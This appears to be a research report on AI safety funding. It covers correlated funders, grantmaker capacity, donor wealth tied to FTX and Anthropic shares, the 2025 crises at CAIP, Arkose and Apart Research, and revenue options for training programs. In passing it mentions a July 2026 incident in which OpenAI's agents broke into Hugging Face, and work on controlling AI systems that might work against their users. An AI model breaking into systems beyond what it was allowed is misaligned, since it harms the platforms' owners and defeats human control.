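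This assumes that the group can operate on either grant alone. If it has hired enough people to need both, it survives only if both funders renew. The chance of that is 64% if they decide independently and 80% if their decisions are perfectly linked. A second funder therefore makes a group safer only if the group could shrink to fit one grant or has enough reserves to replace the other.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety funders' decisions are correlated, but there are several reasons to expect that they are. AI Safety Camp's organizers said that a single evaluator had handled their applications to both the LTFF and SFF. Some of the same people are also involved in the newer programs. Lightcone Commons has 15 evaluators, whose rankings its funders can choose to follow. They include its founder Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the camp for the LTFF; Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF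 and now advises the Transformative AI Fund; and Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund. A group that applies to both Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund may therefore face the same doubts at each.

Funders also publish their opinions for other donors to use. Donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 list of further funding opportunities add money but not an independent judgment. If SFF's evaluators misjudge a group, it could lose both SFF's grant and donations from people who follow the list. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both depend heavily on AI investments, so funders' wealth may be linked too.

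The large funders' decisions are clearly not perfectly correlated, though. SFF increased its giving in 2024 partly because Good Ventures had pulled back. Coefficient Giving turned down AI Safety Camp, but SFF later offered to match donations to it. Muehlhauser also wrote that he knew of specific reasons to doubt some of SFF's recent grantees, so the two funders sometimes disagree. Groups whose work only one of the large funders likes are most at risk.

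### Why more money has not solved the problem

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. But it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on what it considers most important.

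Staff time is the main limit on grantmaking. Manifund estimates that the 13 funders in its table have about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including support staff, or about $13 million in expected grants per person. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the funder approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that it was "hiring aggressively", but its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October.

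When grantmakers are short of time, small grants can seem a poor use of it. If each investigation takes three weeks, a grantmaker can complete about 16 a year. That moves $48 million if the average grant is $3 million, but only $1.6 million if the average is $100,000. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund lists 189 grants from 2025, with an average of $1.7 million, and 75 so far for 2026, with an average of $3.2 million. The 2026 list is incomplete and omits the largest grant, $160 million for Resolution, so the true average is probably higher.

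Much of the growth has gone to a few organizations. Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI together account for almost $300 million of Coefficient Giving's recent commitments, although some of that money is spread over two or three years. Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, and helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

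Several funders specialize in small grants. BlueDot had made 1,276 by November 2026, averaging about $7,000. Its seed grants are larger, but they are for starting new projects. The Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000, and funds existing organizations only for new projects. An established group that needs $700,000 to continue the same work for another year is too large for these programs, and may be too small or too familiar to interest Coefficient Giving. The group can apply to SFF once a year, or to Lightcone Commons, which hopes to run monthly rounds but was still on its first in November.

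Funders have also become more interested in helping to start new organizations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to start AI safety initiatives, offering $200,000 to $2 million for the earliest stage and potentially $200 million or more for those that succeed. According to Muehlhauser's post, important gaps remain for which Coefficient Giving has not received good applications, and finding a founder takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to a proposal.

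Coefficient Giving gives another reason to start and expand organizations now. It expects a wave of new donors, and organizations need time to hire before they can use that money well. The wave is uncertain because much of it depends on AI companies' shares, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

One reader of Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes been an SFF evaluator, doubted that a shortage of grantmakers could explain the gaps. SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The reader named five organizations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. They asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same as SFF, adding that SFF should stop if its method does not work.

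Muehlhauser replied that most of the time gained from new hires on his team would go into strategy and creating organizations, which is slower than responding to applications. That may be the best use of Coefficient Giving's time. But it also means that the staff shortage is partly a matter of priorities, and that hiring more grantmakers may not help existing groups much.

New organizations will also need renewals. Suppose a team can investigate 100 grants a year and has 80 grantees whose grants need renewing annually. If it uses the other 20 investigations to start new organizations, it will have 100 renewals the next year and no time for new grants. To start another 20, it would have to drop existing grantees, hire more staff or make longer grants. Coefficient Giving has made some longer grants, including a three-year grant to Epoch AI and a two-year grant to Redwood Research, but both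 are already among the best-funded groups in the field.

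## Donors whose wealth rests on one asset

A group that loses a grant can replace it only if other donors still have money. If the donors' wealth depends on the same company or industry, a fall in its value can shrink all their gifts at once.

### Why a hundred donors can be riskier than two

Suppose each donor's yearly gift typically varies by 50% around its average. If N donors give the same amount on average,

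variation in total income = variation in one donor's gift × √[(1 + (N − 1) × r) ÷ N]

where r is the correlation between any two donors' gifts. With 100 independent donors, a group's income varies by only 5%. If all 100 own shares in the same company and r is 0.8, it varies by 45%, hardly less than with a single donor. Two independent donors would be safer, at 35%. The concentration index gets this backwards. It is 0.01 for the hundred shareholders and 0.5 for the two independent donors.

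A donor's gifts can fall less than their wealth. An engineer whose shares drop from $10 million to $5 million can still afford to give $50,000. The risk to the organization is greater when donors promise a number of shares instead of a sum of money, or put off giving until the price recovers.

### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund gave away money that Sam Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues had made from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments in AI safety and several other areas. By autumn its public total was about $160 million. Both totals included promises as well as payments, and the fund does not seem to have published how much it had paid.

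In early November, customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX no longer had. Estimates of Bankman-Fried's fortune fell from about $16 billion to almost nothing within days. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

When FTX went bankrupt, grantees still waiting for payment lost money they had planned around, and those already paid could face demands to return it. Under US bankruptcy law, the people winding up a company can often recover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. Charities had usually given FTX nothing in exchange for their grants, so having spent the money in good faith was a weak defense on its own.

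Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities that then housed 80,000 Hours and other organizations, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a technical research group, decided to return $1.25 million. FTX's new managers also went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Uncertainty about repayment could harm a small group as much as a demand for the money. AI Safety Camp had its $255,000 in the bank but did not dare spend it.

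Other funders filled some of the gaps. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and SFF offered them speculation grants. But Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new commitments in the area while it reconsidered its standards, which it then raised. Its main donors had also become poorer, because much of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth was in Meta, whose share price fell by about 64% in 2022. Rising interest rates had hurt both technology shares and cryptocurrency, so the largest remaining funder's donors had less wealth at the same time as grantees needed to replace FTX's money.

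### The money expected from Anthropic

The next large source of donations is likely to be shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In November 2026, the company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. That 80% would be worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The sum is about 60 times what the main AI safety funders were expected to give in 2026, but it is for all causes, not only AI safety, and the pledge does not appear to be legally binding.

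Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with more shares. It had about 5,300 employees at the time of the offering, and many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The company plans to give as well. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.5 trillion, the fund would start with shares worth $75 billion. After a 50% rise, it could hold 7% of a $2.25 trillion company, or about $158 billion, so its wealth would grow faster than the share price. The announcement mentions large donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people as possibilities, with help for workers affected by AI as an example. It sets nothing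 aside for AI safety groups, and Anthropic says its own safety research will stay inside the company.

Anthropic's share price has already moved a lot. It closed at $97.17 on November 19, the first day of trading (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). The next week it fell as low as $73.85, then recovered to $106.45 by November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On December 3 it reached $123.18, a record at the time (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). The table shows what the founders' pledge would be worth at each price.

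| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $144 billion |
| December 3, high | $123.18 | $166 billion |

Some donors have a good reason to keep AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise and safety work will become more urgent. Holding an asset that gains value when a problem gets worse is called mission hedging. It works less well with shares in a single company. A rival with an equally dangerous AI model could take Anthropic's customers, leaving Anthropic's shareholders with less to give.

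The OpenAI Foundation is similarly exposed to OpenAI, in which it owns a large stake. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so one could gain at the other's expense, but a general loss of confidence in AI would hurt both.

### How much of it a nonprofit can spend

Newspaper totals often include money that no charity can use yet. Many donors will put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that lets them take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy.

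| Stage | Can the donor change their mind? | Does a fall in the share price reduce it? | Can a nonprofit spend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to give shares | yes, unless it is binding | yes | no |
| Shares in a donor-advised fund | only about which charity gets the money | yes, until the fund sells them | no |
| Cash in a donor-advised fund | only about which charity gets the money | no | no |
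| Signed grant for a fixed sum | usually not | no, unless the funder runs out of money | not until it is paid |
| Grant paid in cash | no | no | yes |

Money can stay in a donor-advised fund for years, because US law does not set a deadline for paying out each account. Donors who have already taken their tax deduction also have less financial reason to hurry. The chief executive of Daffy, a company that sells these accounts, told the Associated Press that people working in AI are already giving and will give faster than earlier generations. In the same article, the historian Benjamin Soskis expected AI's perceived dangers to make new donors from the industry act urgently, but said few technology executives had managed to give away most of their fortunes.

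Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how much donors with AI company wealth intend to give to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected about $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Both figures cover all causes. If AI safety received 5% of Berger's $40 billion, it would get $2 billion a year, slightly more than its main funders were expected to give in 2026. At 1%, it would get $400 million. Global health and animal welfare groups also hope to attract these donors, and one Anthropic co-founder planned to give to a US government savings program for children.

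### Hiring before the gifts arrive

Suppose that in January 2027 a research group has $600,000 in reserve and a grant of $100,000 a month, which pays for all its current staff. Three Anthropic employees each promise to give it 2,500 shares in June, after the limits on giving end. At $120 a share, these gifts would be worth $900,000. The group immediately hires six more researchers, who cost $75,000 a month in total, and by the end of June it has spent $450,000 of its reserve on them.

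The table shows how long the group could then keep operating if the shares hold their value, and if they fall by half to $60. In the worse cases, the regular funder has also invested in AI and halves its grant from July.

| What happens | Reserve after the June gifts | Monthly shortfall from July | Time until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares stay at $120 | $1,050,000 | $75,000 | 14 months |
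| Shares halve | $600,000 | $75,000 | 8 months |
| Shares halve and the regular grant halves | $600,000 | $125,000 | just under 5 months |
| Same, and two employees postpone their gifts | $300,000 | $125,000 | just over 2 months |
| Shares and regular grant halve, but the group never hired | $1,050,000 | $50,000 | 21 months |

The group loses six months of runway from the fall in the shares, another three from the funder's cut, and more than two from the postponed gifts. A group that considered only the value of the promised shares would have missed most of the danger.

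Waiting could also have hurt the group. If the shares had held their value, it would have given up six months of work by six researchers with no benefit. It could have hired two people instead, at $25,000 a month. In the worst case in the table, it would then have had $600,000 left after the June gifts, enough to cover a monthly shortfall of $75,000 for eight months.

Anthropic is a very different business from FTX. It has large revenues, and its shares trade on a public market, so a charity can sell donated shares the day it receives them. Gifts from its employees are also much less likely to lead to demands for repayment, because the employees own the shares and the company is solvent. But a group that has hired staff in expectation of a promised gift still has to pay them if the money doesn't arrive, whatever the reason.

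### Whether critics can take the money

The new donors' money comes from companies that many AI safety groups are supposed to watch. Some of those groups regard Anthropic as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day trading began.

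An organization can take a shareholder's money and still criticize the company. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, gave MIRI $10 million while MIRI was campaigning to stop the kind of AI development Anthropic does. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, wants SFF to support speed limits and off-switches for AI, according to Manifund. The Center for AI Safety has received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center signed a public statement accusing the company of racing to build AI that could escape human control, which it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

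These examples cannot show how many groups kept quiet. Donors can also change a field without asking anyone to hold back. Suppose half of all groups criticize Anthropic, and donors renew 70% of the critics' grants each year and 80% of the others'. If groups close when they lose their grants, only about a third of the survivors will be critics after five years, even though nobody has changed their opinion. Donors who believe in Anthropic's approach may also prefer technical research to campaigns for a halt, which would similarly shift what the field works on.

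Refusing the money does not solve this problem for the field, and may make it worse. Shares that a critic turns down will probably go to another charity, perhaps one friendlier to the company. A small group that refuses can also give up a lot of money relative to its budget. A single gift of £100,000 from an Anthropic employee would fund all of PauseAI UK's work for a year.

Still, a group whose influence depends on its reputation for independence could lose more than it gains. A Washington Examiner article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), used Anthropic allies' funding to question the independence of organizations that warn about AI. Some safety campaigners may think such groups are too soft on Anthropic, while opponents of regulation accuse them of working for it. An organization that tests AI models for governments probably has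 more to lose from such suspicion than one that runs introductory courses.

The type of donor matters too. Anthropic will own its Public Benefit Fund outright, so a critic applying to it would be asking the company for money. The company has also ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees make their own decisions and may disagree with their employer, but they have jobs and usually shares to protect, while an outside investor has only shares to protect.

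Two funders have adopted rules about this. One, the Astralis Foundation, supports AI safety work in Europe and Asia and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and still hoped to direct about $100 million in 2026. The rule will make it forgo more in donations as Anthropic's employees gain access to their shares. Manifund's description of the rule does not mention outside investors in AI companies, who can have just as much money at stake.

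Coefficient Giving may invest in AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it and Good Ventures give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. This is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy grants free of any financial interest in the companies affected. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The Against Malaria Foundation bears the risk that the shares lose value.

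Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. They have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check who controls the shares or what the money will support. Much of Moskovitz's fortune also came from Meta, another major AI developer, so the transfer does not remove every possible conflict of interest.

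A small group can accept such gifts more safely if it could lose all of them without closing. If employees of AI companies provide $100,000 of a $1 million budget, the group can lose all their gifts over a critical report and still pay most of its staff. It probably could not do so if they provided $600,000, even with an independence policy. Selling donated shares as soon as they arrive also helps, because the group then has no financial interest in the company's success and a later fall in the share price cannot reduce what it has already received.

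## What a funding crisis does to an organization and to the field

In 2025, before much of this new wealth had reached charities, three AI safety groups nearly ran out of money. Two closed and one survived.

| | Center for AI Policy | Arkose | Apart Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Lobbying Congress | Advising machine learning professionals | Training new researchers |
| Needed for one year | $1.6 million | $200,000, plus its remaining cash | $954,800 |
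| Warning to donors | about 30 days | a few weeks | about three weeks |
| Result | closed | closed | raised $619,921 and survived |

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws. In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal that detailed the group's finances. CAIP had ten staff, about $150,000 in cash and costs of at least $133,000 a month. Without new money, it would have to lay everyone off at the end of the month.

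CAIP had applied for grants, but none could arrive in time. One foundation would announce its decision in June, and SFF would probably not pay until September or October. To keep its team until the start of October, CAIP needed about $530,000. That would take more than 50 donors giving $10,000 each, the maximum donation its website accepted.

Raising money had been easy a year earlier, when several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. Green-Lowe estimated that recruiting an employee took 80 hours, while raising the money to pay that person for a year took only one. CAIP kept hiring and reached ten people in January 2025, but that year its funding fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). According to Green-Lowe, none of them offered a specific criticism of its work. They preferred other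 projects, no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, or had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

CAIP had also made mistakes. A former employee later wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in roles that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early, partly because of disagreements about its direction. People familiar with the funders told this employee that such problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

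Fast hiring also used up CAIP's cash. CAIP had averaged about six full-time staff since its launch. If it had kept the team at six from January, at roughly $13,300 per person per month, it would have had about $360,000 at the start of May, enough to last until mid-September. SFF might have paid around then, although it could still have refused.

CAIP's legal status also made a public appeal harder. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby more freely than an ordinary charity. Donations to such groups are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot give to them at all. CAIP did not offer donors the option of funding a smaller version of the organization, either. Green-Lowe argued that its two lobbyists already had to cover all of Congress and could not do their jobs without the rest of the team.

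### Arkose

Arkose held one-on-one calls with professors, research engineers and other experienced people who were new to AI safety. It needed $200,000 to continue for a year and hold 300 to 800 more calls. That is $250 to $670 per call, not counting the cash it already had. Several funders had told Arkose that it fell just short of their standard.

Arkose asked people how much they would give and promised to collect the money only if the total was enough. The offers evidently fell short. The appeal's original title announced that Arkose was closing, which led one reader to think the decision was final. Arkose then changed the title.

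By June 2025 Arkose had spoken to 311 professionals. It reported in its closure notice that 78% of survey respondents said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but only 52% of the professionals responded. If the calls did nothing for the others, the true share is 41%, or about 126 people. Respondents also answered immediately after the call, when they could not yet know how much it would change their careers. Arkose considered speeding up a senior person's move into the field by one to three months a great outcome, so a funder could believe every survey answer and still prefer a program that reached people who would otherwise never have entered the field.

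Over the previous year, Arkose had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work. Most gave little or no feedback. Arkose's best guess was that they feared a poor approach might put senior researchers off AI safety.

### Apart Research

Apart Research runs weekend research competitions and helps some participants become researchers. In mid-2025 it asked for $954,800 to keep eight staff for a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to disband the team.

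Apart had planned its growth on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. It was also confident of a new grant from the LTFF because it had done more than it promised under its last one. The LTFF rejected the application. Apart's leaders said that the evaluator had ranked it second among all the applications the evaluator handled, but that the fund was too short of money for a grant that size.

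The campaign closed in July with $619,921, according to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — Total Funding Raised* (2026). That was 65% of the goal and would cover almost eight months of the planned budget.

The design of the appeal does not obviously explain why Apart survived. Its minimum on Manifund was $10,000, about 1% of the goal, so Apart offered donors much less protection than Arkose did. But Apart had many past participants who could give money or describe how the program had helped them, and it published dozens of their testimonials. It also had other income from research grants and sponsors.

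After its funding crisis, Apart Research reordered its projects and restructured, according to an update it sent to donors. Its founder became chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and was to find a successor while also building a for-profit company called Seldon. Apart Research did not say whether the founder would have stepped back without the crisis.

### Time and staff lost before the money runs out

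Fundraising takes time from the people who know an organization best. CAIP had no fundraiser until October 2024, so Green-Lowe wrote every application while managing the team, recruiting staff and drafting model legislation. The May appeal was the first of six planned posts on why donors should fund advocacy.

None of the three groups published a record of the hours it spent on fundraising. Coefficient Giving's investigations typically take up 20 hours of a group's time. If CAIP had spent that long on each of the eight funders that refused it, the applications would have taken 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Some applications probably took less, since a funder can turn a group down after a brief look.

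Staff also start to leave. When CAIP published its appeal, some of its employees were already looking for other jobs, with Green-Lowe's encouragement. Green-Lowe expected to need to replace some of them even if donors saved the organization. This is only one director's account, but it is credible because admitting this made the appeal less attractive. At 80 hours per recruit, replacing five of the ten staff would have taken one person ten weeks. A gift therefore achieves less after people have left than it would have a few months earlier.

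### Contacts and knowledge

CAIP took 19 months to build its full team. It hired people with long experience in Washington and taught them about AI, and it taught people with a background in AI safety how to lobby. The team held 406 meetings with congressional offices and tried to see most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. When the money ran short, CAIP was following up on fifteen proposals for defense and spending bills. It was also preparing to bring volunteers to Washington in the fall, building on its contacts with student groups at 25 colleges.

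Some of what an organization builds can outlast it. A CAIP employee spent part of their last weeks there compiling the organization's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. But a congressional aide who trusted one lobbyist will not automatically trust the next. AI Safety Camp's organizers likewise warned that their program would be hard to restart once they had moved on.

How much the field lost depends on how useful those contacts were, which is hard to tell. Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress. The former employee admitted that nobody really knows how much CAIP achieved, since it was building relationships for a future moment when Congress might act.

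### Work that follows the money

A group short of funding can try to change itself to fit what funders want. Arkose refused to make major changes to its work for this purpose, partly because it had so little feedback to guide them.

Apart's leaders said in 2025 that restricted grants for particular research projects were fairly easy to get, while money for training people around the world was scarce. In the first half of 2026, Apart received $200,000 for a six-month project to test whether AI models manipulate people (Founders Pledge, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). The EU AI Office needed the tests before its enforcement powers took effect in August. The project may well be more useful than whatever Apart would have done with unrestricted money. But a group that can pay its staff only through such projects will spend less time on training, even if it thinks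 training matters more.

One grant cannot show that Apart changed direction. Evidence from other fields consists largely of researchers' own opinions. *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* records 18 comments from researchers about short grants. Most thought that short grants made it harder to continue a line of research or to study questions that need long-term data. Only one liked them, saying that a deadline makes people work harder. These researchers were used to grants of a few years, while many AI safety groups must renew theirs every year.

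### Moves to AI companies

The claim that funding crises push researchers into AI companies has the least evidence. None of the three groups reported losing staff to an AI company because of a funding shortage, and CAIP's lobbyists were not obvious recruits for one. The claim is still plausible, because AI companies can pay far more than a small nonprofit.

Companies also hire people from programs that are going well. One former Apart Research fellow estimated that the fellowship had advanced their career by 1.5 to 2 years on the way to a research fellowship at Anthropic. Apart counts this as a success. Measuring how a funding crisis affects departures to AI companies would require comparing groups that are short of money with similar groups that are not.

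A researcher who moves to an AI company may keep working on safety. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that AI companies employ so few safety staff that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Someone who joins such a small team could make a real difference, but could no longer examine the company from outside. The field loses more if the researcher goes to work on making AI more powerful.

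### Late grants in medical research

The best measurements of what a funding gap does to people come from biomedical laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds many of these laboratories through the R01, a renewable grant that lasts four or five years. Sometimes the renewal arrives late, for example because Congress has not yet passed a budget.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked universities' payment records to earnings and tax data. They compared how careers changed for people in laboratories whose funding renewal came more than 30 days late and for people in laboratories with no such gap.

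In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a member of the laboratory was later not working in the United States by 3 percentage points. This was a 40% increase, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the increase appears to come from people who left the country permanently. People from the affected laboratories who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than people from laboratories without a gap. Trainees, such as graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, suffered most.

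Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with several grants. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023), an earlier study of spending at 31 universities, helps explain why. In the worst month of a funding gap, laboratories with one R01 spent 96% less than laboratories without a gap, and their spending took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up. Most of the cut was in payments to employees. Laboratories with several R01s kept their total spending steady because they could pay people from their other grants.

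A university can sometimes cover a gap itself, but an administrator told Tham that internal money was harder to get for staff than for other costs. The study could not determine whether gaps reduced the number of papers a laboratory published.

All of these laboratories eventually got their renewal, so delay alone caused the damage. CAIP and Arkose faced refusals as well as delays. They also had no university that could give a researcher a teaching job for a few months. In these respects, the NIH results probably understate the danger to a small nonprofit.

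The effects on employment and pay may not carry over to AI safety organizations. An engineer with machine learning skills can usually find another job quickly, often for more money. That protects the engineer but makes it easier to leave the organization. The NIH also did not delay renewals at random, and may have given priority to the laboratories it thought were better.

The value of a second grant is the finding most likely to apply to AI safety. Apart had other sources of income and survived, while CAIP had no guaranteed income. Three organizations are too few to establish the pattern, and laboratories with several grants may be stronger in other ways. A second grant helps only if its restrictions allow the group to pay the same people.

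### The case for letting organizations close

Funders cannot keep every group open, and they should not try, because rescuing a group just because it is in trouble leaves less money for a better group that is not in trouble. For example, the $1.6 million that CAIP needed for a year was eight times what Arkose requested.

Suppose a funder starts 20 projects a year and half of them turn out badly. If it never stops funding any of them, it will be supporting 50 bad projects and 50 good ones after five years. It could avoid this by backing only safe projects, but then it would miss the unusual ideas that might do the most good. If nothing in the field ever closes, funders are either taking too few risks or failing to learn from them.

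Closures also free staff to work elsewhere. AI safety organizations struggle to find experienced managers, operations staff and people who understand both policy and technology. Someone with those skills may do more good at a strong organization than at a weak one, but might stay at the weak one out of loyalty to colleagues.

The funders' refusals are also evidence about how much the field lost. One commenter with knowledge of the decisions wrote that several funders willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP and decided against it for their own reasons. Arkose fell just short of funders' standards, so the funders expected their money to do at least slightly more good elsewhere. If their estimates were right, the field lost very little when the $200,000 went to the next-best project instead.

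Closures can be good, as this argument says, but nobody seems to have tested whether these two were. The funders presumably gave the money to something else, and outsiders can't tell whether that did more good. Nobody seems to have published where most of the staff went, either. The field may have gained if CAIP's lobbyists joined stronger AI safety groups, but if they went back to ordinary lobbying, it lost people it had spent months training.

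The evidence is mixed on whether other groups took up the closed organizations' work. Several other groups lobby on AI safety, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the AI Policy Network. But the former CAIP employee knew of none that was still developing laws as ambitious as CAIP's, and wanted someone to found a successor. One reader of Arkose's closure notice did not think any other group was doing the same work. Arkose hoped another team would try to do it, and offered to help. All of these people liked the closed organizations, so they may have overlooked replacements or overrated the need for them.

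Replacing an organization also takes time. If a new group needs six months before it can do useful work, it will work for only 18 months of its first two years, while an existing group would have worked for all 24. The new group must therefore be a third more effective to accomplish as much. Over five years, it needs to be only 11% more effective. People who expect advanced AI within a few years should therefore be more reluctant to close a working group in the hope that someone will build a better one. There is no such delay if the money goes to an existing organization that can use it immediately.

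Closing an organization gradually has all the benefits of closing it suddenly. With six months' notice, staff could also introduce their contacts to other groups, finish their projects and look for work at places that need them. By CAIP's own figures, it would have had less than $20,000 left after paying its costs for May, and that had to cover unused vacation days, unexpected bills and the work of shutting down.

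### Losses in a growing field

The field grew quickly despite these closures. By one rough estimate, about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. That is an average increase of about 230 people a year, a pace that would offset the loss of CAIP's ten jobs in just over two weeks. The number of organizations doing technical research had been growing by 24% a year.

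These figures show growth better than losses. The 2025 estimate comes from a list of 115 entries that leaves out CAIP and Arkose and counts Apart Research twice. It also misses people who work on AI safety at universities and other places that do not specialize in it.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026, but funding has continued to spread to more groups. Manifund reports that SFF recommended 115 grants in its 2026 main round, up from 88 in 2025. Some organizations have also disappeared without running out of money. Timaeus, for example, merged with Resolution, and its researchers did not have to leave the field.

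A headcount does not show which people are hard to replace. AI safety fellowship programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete them in 2026, roughly twice the number who worked at AI safety organizations the year before. The field has plenty of beginners but too few senior researchers to supervise them, and Arkose was trying to recruit senior researchers.

Advocates were also scarce. CAIP's staff made up less than 1% of the 1,100 people in the field, but only about 500 of those people worked on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical matters. People at CAIP estimated that the field had three policy researchers for every advocate. If that ratio held for all 500, there were about 125 advocates, and losing CAIP's team was equivalent to losing 8% of them.

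## How training programs and small nonprofits can sustain themselves

The Center for AI Policy, Arkose and Apart Research all depended on grants they had to keep winning. A training program could also get income from participants and employers, because both benefit from it. So far, no such source comes close to replacing foundation funding.

### Where the money can come from

General support from a foundation is the most useful funding, because a program can spend it on salaries, courses or savings. It also tends to be the largest source of income. Coefficient Giving's three-year grant to BlueDot Impact in 2025 was $25,649,888, according to Good Ventures. But a program that depends on one such grant has a strong reason to run the courses its funder prefers.

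Small donors would give a program more independence, but few training programs have many of them. MATS, the largest AI safety fellowship, lists its donors in *Financial Transparency*. In 2025, one named individual, a donor-advised fund provider and Manifund together gave it $72,400, about 0.35% of its cash donations. Public appeals also favor needs that make a good story, such as preventing a closure, over routine expenses such as a bookkeeper's salary.

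Few training programs charge participants. BlueDot's courses are free, and MATS pays its fellows. ML4Good (2026) asks bootcamp participants to pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) was a course held on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. It cost A$18,880, or A$899 for each of 21 participants, according to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*. Many software engineers could afford a fee of A$899, but it would not have covered staff pay or room hire, because volunteers organized the course and two organizations donated the rooms. Paying one organizer in each city A$50 an hour for the Saturdays alone would have added A$500 per participant.

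TARA charged a refundable deposit of A$150 and gave A$165 back to everyone who finished. Nineteen people did, so the program paid out A$285 in bonuses and kept at most A$300 from the two who dropped out. The deposit was meant to improve attendance, and it earned the program at most A$15. A nonrefundable fee would favor people with money, though a program could charge those whose employers pay for training and waive the fee for students.

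Employers who hire graduates could also pay training programs. Recruitment agencies commonly charge about 20% of a new employee's first-year salary. At that rate, a program that placed five people a year in $120,000 jobs would earn $120,000. BlueDot Impact already does some of an agency's work. In its *Case for support 2024 2026*, it told donors in 2024 that it shared data on participants with Anthropic, GovAI and other organizations looking for staff. The document did not mention a fee.

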